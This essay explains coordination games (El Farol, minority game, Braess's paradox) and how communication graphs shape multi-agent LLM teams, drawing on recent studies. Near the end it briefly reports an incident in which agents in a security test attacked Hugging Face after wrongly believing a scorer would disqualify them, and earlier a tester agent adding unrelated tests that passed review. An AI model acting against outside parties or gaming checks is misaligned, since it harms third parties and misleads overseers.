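The argument assumes that people with the same forecast do the same thing. If each person instead went with a probability of 60%, about 60 would come, and a shared forecast of "about 60" would be roughly right. People can also avoid the problem by making different forecasts from one another. Arthur gave each of his simulated visitors several simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and each visitor followed whichever rule had recently been most accurate. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) explains that attendance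 then averages close to the threshold, though it fluctuates a great deal from week to week. The variety of rules stops the visitors from settling into a cycle of full and empty evenings.

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents each choose one of two options, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible recent history. If agents remember which side won in the last two rounds, there are four histories, so a strategy is a list of four choices. Each agent tracks how well each of its strategies would have done and plays the one with the best record.

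With 101 agents, at most 50 can win in any round. This holds for every set of agents, so it is one of the few results that structure determines in the strict sense defined earlier. How close the group comes to 50 winners depends on the agents. If they all choose by tossing a coin, about 46 or 47 win on average, and if they all reason identically, none win.

Agents can sometimes learn to do much better than they would by tossing coins. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes El Farol simulations in which each agent keeps separate scores for going and for staying at home after each level of attendance, and updates them from experience. One parameter sets how often agents depart from the higher-scoring action. With few departures, the agents got stuck in partly coordinated patterns. With a moderate number,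 they reached the best possible use of the bar, provided they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. With too many, they did worse than they would have by tossing coins. In the successful groups, most agents settled into fixed habits while one kept switching, which benefited everyone except that agent.

### Seven agents and two places

Suppose seven agents share a resource that can serve two of them at once, so the capacity ratio is 2/7. If each agent tries to use it with probability 2/7, two agents try on average, which matches the capacity. The chance that nobody tries is (5/7)^7, or 9.5%. The chance that exactly one tries is 26.6%, and the chance that exactly two try is 31.9%. In the remaining 32% of rounds, at least three try and the resource is overloaded. A lower probability would cause fewer overloads but leave more places unused.

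The results change if some agents always make the same choice as each other. In the table below, the agents form blocs whose members all try or all hold back. In every row except the third, each bloc tries with a probability equal to the capacity ratio, so average demand still matches capacity.

| Who moves together | Overload at capacity 2 | Overload at capacity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32% | 36% |
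| Blocs of 3, 3 and 1, each choosing independently | 49% | 33% |
| Blocs of 3, 3 and 1, the two large ones always choosing opposite actions | 100% | 0% |
| All seven | 29% | 57% |

At capacity 2, either bloc of three is enough to overload the resource. If the two large blocs always do the opposite of each other, one of them tries in every round, so every round fails. At capacity 4, one large bloc and the single agent fit together, so the same opposition prevents overload altogether. The agents in the third row behave the same way in both columns.

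The last row shows why the choice of damage measure matters. When all seven agents move together at capacity 2, overload occurs slightly less often than with independent agents, but every overload involves seven agents competing for two places.

### Johnson's five levels of sophistication

Johnson tested seven agents built on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Two of the agents used the same model. The models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, few enough to run on a device without an internet connection.

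In each round, a model receives a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4," that lists how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds. It assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Code outside the model then adds up the probabilities of all numbers within capacity. This sum, f, is the forecast chance that there will be room. The agent is not given the capacity.

Each agent also has a disposition, a number p between 0 and 1, that determines how it uses the forecast. It tries to gain access with probability p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f). If f is 0.9, an agent with p = 1 (a pure follower) tries 90% of the time, and an agent with p = 0 (a pure anti-follower) tries 10% of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast. The seven agents started with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1.

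An agent scores a point if it gets access in a round without overload, or if it holds back in a round with overload. Otherwise it loses a point. Johnson compared five kinds of population at every capacity from 1 to 6.

| Level | Models | Agents adjust p | Agents form blocs | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculation |
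| 3 | Different | No | No | Experiment |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Experiment |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Experiment |

For each of the three experimental levels, he did 20 runs of 500 rounds, each with a different random seed (the starting point for the random numbers), and discarded the first 50 rounds of each run.

When the resource was scarce, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Levels 4 and 5 also overloaded it often, level 4 more than level 5. Above a capacity ratio of about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload and were the best of the five. The curves crossed near a ratio of 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. In the groups of 15, adding blocs reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

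Johnson explains this by the sizes of the groups the agents form. At level 5, the agents usually split within about 50 rounds into two opposing groups of three and a single agent. One group consisted of the three GPT-2 agents, which tended to follow their forecasts, and the other of three agents that tended to oppose theirs. He concludes that whether sophistication helps "depends entirely on a single number", the capacity ratio, which a designer can know in advance. A city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should therefore give the cars identical cheap software, while a city with five stations should invest in different models that learn.

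At a capacity of 1, the followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time, while the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Holding back during an overload counts as a win. Because only 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must come from rounds in which the followers did not use the resource. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting from collective failure, but in those rounds the followers avoided the overload without getting any use of the resource. A car that stays away from a jammed charging station likewise avoids the queue but does not get charged.

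### Does the capacity ratio decide the outcome?

We can learn little about simple agents from the success of level 1, because Johnson builds the right answer into them. He labels them identical language models, but in his calculation each one tries at random with a probability of exactly C/N. The agents at the higher levels know neither C nor N and have to act on forecasts. The comparison therefore shows that choosing at random with a well-calibrated probability can work better than acting on uncalibrated forecasts. A designer who knows C and N well enough to set that probability could also program a rota, which would avoid overload completely.

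Johnson also designed the blocs. At level 5, a rule measures each agent's loyalty to its group and moves disloyal agents to the group whose disposition best matches their own. Johnson acknowledges that this rule is not part of the models and that nobody knows whether such agents would form groups by themselves. The crossover remained when he varied the rule and started the agents with random dispositions, so it does not depend on one exact setting.

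Some of the overload also occurs because anti-followers are, by definition, likely to try when their model forecasts that there will probably be no room. At a capacity of 1, if the forecast chance of room is 10%, each pure anti-follower tries 90% of the time, and two trying at once are enough for an overload. Agents that all followed a sensible forecast would behave differently at the same capacity ratio.

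The capacity ratio alone is therefore not sufficient. The outcome depends on whether a bloc fits within the capacity, and the size of the blocs depends on the agents. Two opposing blocs that each contain a little under half the population will fit once capacity reaches about half the population, which explains a crossover near 0.5. If five of the seven agents moved together, their bloc would not fit until capacity reached five. The capacity ratio is part of the structure, and changing it can turn the same behaviour from harmful to harmless, as the third row of the earlier table shows, but the ratio at which this happens depends on how the agents tend to act.

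### Larger models

Johnson supports his claim about intelligence with a companion study of commercial models, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). In its 43 experiments, three or four agents shared one or two places for 30 to 100 rounds. The scoring was the same, but these agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and the researchers told them to maximise their own total score. The agents could not communicate.

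With four agents and two places, groups of larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent tried to use the resource at random half the time, they would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Johnson's article presents the results as confirmation that more capable models do worse. The companion study qualifies the comparison because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. It gives no margins of error for the two figures.

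The agents also had no reason to meet the standard set by the random benchmark. They were told to win points, and the scoring encourages them to try for access too often. If exactly two of the four agents get access, the other two each lose a point for staying away, even though there was no room for them. If all four try independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 65% for none of them to gain by changing its own. The resource is then overloaded in about 57% of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models behaved roughly as one would expect from their objective and the scoring rule, but the larger models overloaded the resource more than self-interest would explain.

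Disposition had a much greater effect than model size. Mori and Johnson gave all three agents in a group the same personality, described in one or two sentences, and let them share a single place.

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Likes to do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Expects recent attendance to continue | 81% |
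| Optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

If each player decided whether to go by flipping a coin weighted to the capacity ratio (capacity divided by the number of players), the place would be overloaded in 25.9% of rounds. Mori and Johnson calculate that the figure would be 50% if players chose so as to maximise the expected number of winners. One sentence in the prompt moved the share of overloaded rounds from 25% to 89%, with the same capacity, players and scoring.

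Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to similar reasoning, which makes agents act in step and so widens the swings in demand. Their own measurements do not fit this well for the groups with a shared personality, where agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents that choose independently but each try 80% of the time will overload a single place in 90% of rounds, so trying too often explains the optimists' result without any synchronisation. The "tribalism" in the study's title refers to three statistical categories of agents with similar habits, such as frequent or rare requests. The members of a tribe did not know of one another and often played in different experiments.

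None of the categories behaved like random choice with the right probability. In the most cautious category, the longest stretch without access averaged 73.5 rounds, while the most persistent category asked for access in 84.5% of rounds but seldom got it. A literature review in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) also concludes that language models have trouble with games whose equilibrium requires random choices, unless something outside the model supplies the randomness. Mori and Johnson therefore suggest having a model set the probability and a random-number generator make each choice.

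### Agents that talk at the bar

In Takata, Masumori and Ikegami's *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 copies of GPT-4o move around a grid that contains a bar. They have no assigned goal, and their prompt mentions the bar but contains no instruction to go there. Agents can send messages to others nearby. Those inside the bar learn whether it is comfortable, and it stops being comfortable when 12 agents are present.

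Most agents went to the bar anyway. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. Agents inside chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Those that had been inside longer were less likely to leave. In one run, an agent repeatedly went outside to make room for the others.

Takata and colleagues also replaced the word "bar" with "library" and changed nothing else. Agents had gathered in groups before entering the bar, but they went to the library individually. As in the earlier experiments with fish and rubbish, agents behaved differently when the story changed but the rules did not. Nobody had asked the agents to keep the bar comfortable, so attendance above the threshold is not evidence that they failed to coordinate. If their messages are a guide, they may have valued company more than space.

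### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

Overuse on the internet often harms people other than those who cause it, unlike at El Farol, where visitors suffer from the crowd they help to create. In a blog post of March 2025, Drew DeVault, the founder of the small code-hosting service SourceHut, reported dozens of brief outages a week. He blamed crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, which he believed were collecting training data for language models. According to DeVault, they requested pages that take a lot of computation to generate, such as the full history of every project, and ignored the file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. Their requests came from tens of thousands of IP addresses, which made it hard to limit any one crawler.

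This is one operator's account, and he had to infer who ran the crawlers. Many crawlers are also simple programs that don't use a language model. But the case shows an imbalance that the El Farol model leaves out, because a crawler whose request fails can try again later with almost no loss, while the site's staff and human users deal with the outage. Crawlers therefore have little reason to hold back after a crowded round, and the self-correction that keeps attendance at the bar near its threshold may never begin. If the site charged for each request, or required a small computation before answering, crowding would burden the crawlers too.

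### Braess's paradox

In some networks, adding capacity to relieve congestion makes every user worse off. This effect is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) illustrates it with 40 drivers who travel from A to B through either C or D. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through C and last on the route through D.

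The drivers split evenly, 20 on each route, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If one driver switched routes, their trip would take 66 minutes.

Now suppose somebody opens a free link from C to D that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the first narrow road, the link and then the second narrow road. The first driver to do this needs only 20 + 21 = 41 minutes, but delays the drivers already on the second narrow road. The others have the same reason to switch, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with everybody on it, and so is always faster than a wide one. All 40 drivers end up on both narrow roads and need 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, since a route with a wide road would take 85 minutes.

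The link could slightly shorten the average journey, to 64.7 minutes, if a planner sent four drivers across it and divided the other 36 evenly. Journeys get longer because each driver chooses the fastest route for themselves. *On Information Controls* (2026) points out that the link may have existed all along and the drivers may have only just learned of it. For software agents, announcing a shortcut can therefore do the same harm as building one. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites reports of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

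### How bad can selfish routing be?

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. This bound holds for networks of any shape or size.

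A version of Braess's network reaches the limit of 4/3 exactly. *On Information Controls* describes one unit of traffic divided over two routes, where each driver has a cost of 1.5. In the standard form of this example, each route has one road whose cost equals its share of the traffic and another whose cost is always 1. When a link with zero cost opens between the routes, every driver uses both of the roads whose cost depends on traffic. Each driver then has a cost of 2, which is 4/3 of 1.5.

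The proof uses the assumption about goals in its first step. Let x be the traffic on a road in equilibrium, y the traffic on it under the best plan, and ax + b the delay, where a and b are not negative.

1. In equilibrium every driver is already on the fastest available route. If the delays stayed fixed and everyone moved to the routes in the best plan, total travel time could not fall. So the sum of x(ax + b) over all roads is at most the sum of y(ax + b).
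2. On each road, y(ax + b) equals y(ay + b) + ay(x − y). The last term is at most ax²/4, because y(x − y) is greatest when y is half of x.
3. That term is therefore at most a quarter of x(ax + b). Adding up all the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is then no more than the best total, which gives the limit of 4/3.

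The limit thus requires drivers who minimise their own travel time and know the delays well enough to do so. If they all wanted to minimise total travel time instead, the best plan would be an equilibrium. If drivers follow the crowd, the ratio of their total travel time to the minimum can exceed the limit by any amount. Suppose there are ten identical roads, each with a delay equal to its share of the traffic. Self-interested drivers spread out and face a delay of 0.1, but if everyone follows the majority onto one road, the delay is 1, ten times as long. Even with self-interested drivers, the ratio can be far larger if delays rise much more steeply than linearly with traffic.

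*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses populations in which some players minimise their own cost and the rest choose whatever most players choose. In the paper's example network, a new link does harm under a wider range of conditions when some players herd than when none do. But if a designer can influence where the herd goes first, the link can make the network more efficient, and the gain increases with the size of the herd. The self-interested players always benefit from the herd. A road planner who assumes that everybody optimises could therefore overestimate or underestimate the benefit of a new link.

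### Language models choosing routes

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested this kind of network with 18 copies of GPT-4o, which chose routes for 40 rounds with instructions to minimise their own costs. Without the extra link, an even split costs each agent 300 points. With it, all 18 take the new route in equilibrium, at a cost of 360 each. The researchers varied whether the prompt gave a full transcript of earlier rounds or a summary, whether it showed all the agents' routes or only the agent's own, and whether it reported the agent's payoffs or its regret, which is how much more it could have earned on the best route.

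| Description of earlier rounds | Average number of agents on the new route |
|---|---|
| Transcript, everyone's routes, payoffs | 4.7 |
| Summary, everyone's routes, payoffs | 10.9 |
| Transcript, own routes, regret | 17.5 |
| Summary, own routes, regret | 17.7 |
| Human players in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |

The first four rows have the same network, model and instructions, and differ only in the account of the past. Changing that account moved the group from far off the equilibrium to almost exactly on it.

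In the game without the link, agents given full transcripts tended to crowd onto the same route, as in the El Farol problem. About 15% of them were on the less crowded route in an average round, compared with about 40% when the agents received summaries and 50% in equilibrium. In one published history, 13 agents take the first route, then 17 take the second, and then 14 take the first again. Each agent sees which route was less crowded in the last round and moves there along with most of the others. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with transcripts often reacted only to the latest round. Telling the agents less about the others made them switch routes less often.

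Summaries improved payoffs in the game without the link but generally lowered them in the game with it. Agents that better identified their own interests found the new route sooner, which produced the paradox more fully. The researchers tested only one model, now more than two years old, and suggest repeating the experiment with models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Such a model might infer in the first round that the new route is never worse for the agent that takes it. If all 18 agents inferred this, each would pay 360 from the start.

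## How the communication graph spreads answers and errors

The route-choosing agents in the last section could see earlier choices but could not send messages. Agents that work as a team usually exchange messages, and the communication graph determines who hears an answer, how many agents rewrite it on the way, and who can correct it.

In a **chain**, each agent is linked only to the one before it and the one after it. Joining the two ends gives a **ring**. A **star** has one hub linked to every other agent, and the outer agents, or leaves, are not linked to each other. In a **fully connected** graph, or mesh, every pair of agents is linked. A **modular** graph has groups with many links inside them and few between them. Links can also run one way, as when a research agent passes notes to a writing agent, which passes a draft to an editing agent.

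The diameter of a graph is the number of links a message must cross between the two agents that are furthest apart. With 100 agents and two-way links, the diameter is 99 in a chain, 50 in a ring, 2 in a star and 1 in a fully connected graph. The fully connected graph has 4,950 links, while the other three have 99 or 100.

### Averaging with neighbours

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of how opinions spread over a graph. Each agent starts with a number, such as an estimate of a cost. In every round, each agent simultaneously replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers, and the weights never change. If a message can get from any agent to any other, and each agent gives some weight to its own number, the whole group ends up with the same number.

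Suppose five agents each update their answer every round to the equally weighted average of their own answer and their neighbours' answers. The correct answer is 100, and four agents start with it, but one starts with 165. If the agents form a star with the wrong agent at the hub, the hub averages 165 and four 100s in the first round and gets 113. Each leaf averages 100 and 165 and gets 132.5. After the second round the hub is at 128.6 and the leaves are at 122.75, and the group eventually settles on 125.

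A quicker way to get this result is to multiply each agent's number by how many numbers it averages, including its own, and add up the products. When all links run both ways, this total stays the same from round to round, because an agent that averages k numbers also has its own number included in k averages. In the star, the hub averages five numbers and each leaf two, so the total is 5 × 165 + 4 × 2 × 100 = 1,625. Once all agents hold the same number x, the total is 13x, so x is 125. The hub's starting number therefore has a weight of 5/13, or 38%, in the final consensus, and each leaf's has a weight of 2/13. In a ring, every agent averages three numbers, so each starting number has a weight of 3/15, or 20%.

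| Graph | Position of the wrong agent | Its share of the consensus | The group settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Hub | 38% | 125 |
| Star | Leaf | 15% | 110 |
| Ring | Any | 20% | 113 |
| Chain | One of the middle three | 23% | 115 |
| Chain | End | 15% | 110 |
| Fully connected | Any | 20% | 113 |

The spectral gap measures how fast the agents reach agreement. The weights form a matrix P with one row per agent, and each round multiplies the list of the agents' numbers by P. For some patterns of numbers, this only scales the whole pattern by a factor, called an eigenvalue. When all agents hold the same number, the factor is 1, so agreement lasts. Every other such pattern is a form of disagreement and shrinks each round. The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of the factor for the pattern that shrinks most slowly. In the star, the difference between two leaves halves each round and no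 pattern shrinks more slowly, so the gap is 0.5.

With five agents, the slowest-fading disagreement falls to 1% of its original size after one round in the fully connected graph, 7 in the star, 8 in the ring and 26 in the chain. With 100 agents, the star still needs only 7 rounds, but the ring needs about 3,500. The star's drawback is that its hub still has about a third of the influence over the consensus, compared with 1% for each agent in the ring.

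In a modular graph, agents can agree within their own group long before the whole graph agrees. If a single link joins two fully connected groups of five, each group nearly agrees within itself after one round. The difference between the groups is still more than half its initial size after ten rounds, and takes about 77 rounds to fall to 1%.

These results assume that all the agents are disposed to average. If the agent with the wrong answer never changes it, all the agents in any of these graphs end up at 165, and that agent's position affects only how long this takes. Two stubborn agents with different numbers prevent the group from ever agreeing.

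### Errors along a chain

Language models usually pass text to each other, and each agent that rewrites it can add a mistake. If each of 12 agents in a one-way chain has a 5% chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrects, the final text has no errors about 54% of the time.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a calculation on the graph could warn designers of such problems before they run any agents. They compute the matrix M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, which adds up the influence of every agent on every other along paths of all lengths. I is the identity matrix, and γ = 0.9 discounts each extra step by 10%. They take three numbers from M:

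- The spectral radius, the size of M's largest eigenvalue, should predict how far errors grow.
- The gap between its two largest eigenvalues should predict how fast agents agree.
- The condition number, which compares the inputs that M magnifies most and least, should predict how sensitive the result is to a disturbance.

The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their task was to update a record by fixed rules in 12 steps. The researchers ran 100 trials for each graph. In the chain, one agent handled each step. In the star, four agents made proposals at each step and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, criticised each other's proposals and voted.

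| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average cumulative error | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 28.61 | 13.00 |
| Average change in the result after a disturbance | 238 | 444 | 247 |

Ranking the three graphs by condition number gave the correct order of sensitivity, but a random ranking would do so one time in six, and the chain and the mesh were nearly tied. The eigenvalue gap only partly matched the speed of agreement. Judging by the spectral radius, the chain should have been the most stable graph, but it made the most errors.

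The reason is that M describes what happens to a disturbance already in the system. In a one-way chain, a disturbance passes to the last agent and then disappears, so the chain looks stable. But M has no term for the new errors that agents add as they work, so Parks and Alharthi model each step as the correct update plus a random error of typical size σ. After T steps, the accumulated error is about σ√T, and its sum over all steps grows as T^(3/2). If k agents make proposals at each step and the group averages them, their errors partly cancel, which divides the total by √k. For k = 4, the model predicts twice as much error in the chain as in the other two graphs. In the experiment, the chain had about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much.

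This noise model explains the observed order better than the corrected measure that Parks and Alharthi derive from it. Their measure multiplies the spectral radius by 1 for the chain and by about a half for the other graphs. With their figures, the result is 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the star and the mesh, so the chain still looks safest.

Averaging also reduces only errors that differ between agents. If all four agents tend to round up, their average is too high, and the drift grows with every step no matter how many agents take part. Copies of one model may well share such a bias. The star and the mesh made several model calls per step while the chain made one, so extra computation may explain some of their advantage.

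Logs from more realistic tasks also contain signs of information loss along chains. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the types of failure in 851 logged runs. In layered pipelines, which only pass work forward, agents disproportionately withheld information or ignored what they had received, so facts from early stages never reached later ones. Where agents shared a pool of messages, they more often departed from the specification or contradicted earlier work. In one such run, a reviewer asked that a file-transfer tool handle interrupted transfers. The tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these passed the next review, although all the agents could read the original request.

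The runs used different software frameworks, which could explain some of the differences. However, Liu and colleagues report the same broad pattern in further runs, including 408 that used a single framework for all graphs.

### The same model on different graphs

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model and prompts fixed and changed only the graph. Their test suite, MAFBench, includes AgentsNet, a set of coordination puzzles in which agents can message only their neighbours. Groups had 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents. Besides fully connected graphs, chains and hierarchies, the researchers tested three sparser types:

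- Small-world graphs have mostly local links and a few long shortcuts.
- Scale-free graphs have a few agents with very many links.
- Delaunay graphs link points on a plane to nearby points.

Agents on sparse graphs did well at puzzles that they can solve locally. In one, each agent must choose a colour different from its neighbours'. With 100 agents, the success rate was 98% on the small-world graph, 97% on the scale-free graph and 81% on the Delaunay graph.

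To solve the consensus puzzle, all agents must settle on the same value. Only fully connected groups succeeded consistently, and they took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, the fully connected group used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the small-world group used 10.7 million over 15 rounds and failed. But full connection did badly when agents had to pair off with one partner each, perhaps because every agent could approach every other. With 50 agents, its success rate on that puzzle was 24%, compared with 68% on the scale-free graph.

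Orogat and colleagues conclude that coordination depends on topology rather than agent intelligence. Their experiment cannot show that intelligence doesn't matter, because it tested these graphs with only one model and ran each configuration once. Consensus was also possible on the sparse graphs. The researchers set the number of rounds to twice the graph's diameter plus one, which is enough for a message to cross the graph and come back. If each agent had repeated the smallest value it had heard so far, the group would have agreed in time on every one of these graphs. The failure to agree therefore depends on the agents as well as on the graph.

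*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams of up to four agents the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams were stars, decentralised teams were fully connected, and hybrid teams were stars with some links between the leaves.

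| | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis, compared with one agent | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Planning in Minecraft, compared with one agent | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |
| Estimated error amplification in the logs (one agent = 1) | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news, but in the Minecraft task each step depends on the previous one. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while a centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

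The amplification figures in the last row estimate, from token use in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not failure rates; teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Independent agents exchange no messages, so errors cannot spread between them, and their figure of 17.2 reflects the fact that no one checked their work. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency, amplification had no significant effect on performance.

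Their regression also suggests that the value of a structure depends on the task. Model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents together explained 36.0% of the variation in performance on held-out data, and adding measures of coordination raised this only to 36.3%. But the full regression, which also includes interactions with the task, correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a rule based only on model capability.

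### Larger groups and rival camps

Members of a team often have different evidence as well as different tasks. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies this with a guessing game in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and the group tries to name the country. This design gives precise control over what each agent knows. In the pairwise version, one agent at a time sends its guess, sometimes with a reason, to another, and each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

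With GPT-4o agents, discussion improved on the initial guesses, and accuracy peaked at 16 agents. Small groups often agreed on a wrong country. Larger groups did so less often but split more often between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one example with the French flag, 4 agents had too little decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. A piece with only white and red fits both flags.

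A larger group is more likely to contain rare kinds of evidence. Suppose 20% of the pieces of evidence identify the right country and 3% point firmly to a rival. In a group of 4, there is a 41% chance that nobody holds a piece identifying the right country. In a group of 16, that chance is only 3%, while the chance that nobody holds a misleading piece is still 61%. In a group of 64, the chance that nobody holds a misleading piece drops to 14%. Camps form because agents with strong evidence for either country tend to hold their position, like the stubborn agents in the averaging model, and keep winning over undecided agents. According to the statistical-physics model that Pavlova and Tanaka fit to the game, average accuracy falls only if undecided agents also lean somewhat towards the rival.

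The best group size depends on the task and on what is being measured. In app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but this doesn't show which group size is most accurate.

Pavlova and Tanaka also replaced one agent's piece of the German flag with a more informative one. Three of the eight agents started with identical pieces, so the new piece improved the evidence of whichever one received it by the same amount. It helped the group most when it went to the agent whose messages reached the others soonest. Giving better pieces to one-eighth of the agents raised accuracy by 40% on average in groups of 8, but by only about 17% in groups of 128.

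Which model did better depended on the communication graph. With eight agents, GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4 when agents talked in pairs, but worse when everyone saw all the guesses. In a third arrangement, a manager who saw no part of the flag collected the observers' reports and decided. With the same observers, accuracy was 57% when GPT-5.4 was the manager and about 48% when GPT-4o was. Stronger instructions to take the others' evidence into account raised accuracy from 54% to 81% when everyone could see all the guesses. In pairwise talks, such instructions helped only up to a point, because agents that relied too heavily on their peers could also spread wrong guesses.

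Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split safer than agreement on a false belief, because some agents can still argue for the truth. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. According to an independent investigation, a few agents had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their logs and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a shared message board and helped motivate the attack. Few agents expressed ethical hesitation, and those that did rarely acted on it.

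### When one agent could do the whole task

If one agent can do a task alone, a designer can avoid communication problems by not forming a team. Capable models make this option more attractive. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In a 2026 revision of their paper, single agents solved 52% of problems on average on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while teams solved between 44% and 51%. Three of the four team structures were within three percentage points of the single agent, which is too close to rank them with only 20 problems per combination.

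But the choice of graph still matters when a single agent is capable of the task. In the Minecraft task, one agent succeeded 57% of the time, but hybrid teams still succeeded about twice as often as independent teams (35% against 17%). In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) removed random links from automatically designed graphs for general-knowledge and coding questions, which a single model can also attempt. Most removals lowered accuracy, though a few left it unchanged or improved it.

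Better models may still become less sensitive to the graph. Orogat and colleagues found that a stronger model was less sensitive to another design feature, a rigid format for plans. The format cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 80% to 48% on a set of mathematics problems, mostly because the model failed to follow it. Claude Opus 5 scored 95% with or without the format. The team did not repeat the consensus puzzle with stronger models, so it is unknown whether such models would also agree on sparse graphs.

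Often, however, a single agent is not an option, because no agent has all the information or the authority to act for everyone. Each player in the Flag Game sees only part of the flag, and assistants that work for different users cannot merge into one just because each has become more capable.

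## Conventions that no agent was told to adopt

The Flag Game has a right answer, so a group that agrees on Peru when the flag is French is wrong. Agents also have to agree on matters that have no right answer. For example, they can write either the day or the month first in a date, as long as they all use the same order.

A shared choice of this kind is a convention, which differs from a consensus reached on evidence. If everybody else switched, an agent that writes the day first would have a good reason to switch too, but an agent that has seen a decisive piece of the French flag would not, because the others' change of mind doesn't alter the flag.

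### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the classic rules. Each agent keeps a list of words, and at each step a speaker and a hearer are picked at random. The speaker proposes a word. If the hearer already has it, both delete all their other words, and if not, the hearer adds it to its list. The whole group ends up with one word, although each step involves only two agents. A language model acting as the hearer sometimes breaks these rules by rejecting a word on its list, or by accepting an unfamiliar word and deleting the rest of the list.

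Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), adapted the game for groups of 24 copies of a model. Two randomly chosen agents simultaneously name a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points, given what its partner does. The prompt doesn't mention a group, and agents earn nothing for agreement beyond the pair.

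Partners seldom matched at first, but by round 15 one letter had become dominant in the groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Groups of Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also settled on one.

### A preference that appears only with experience

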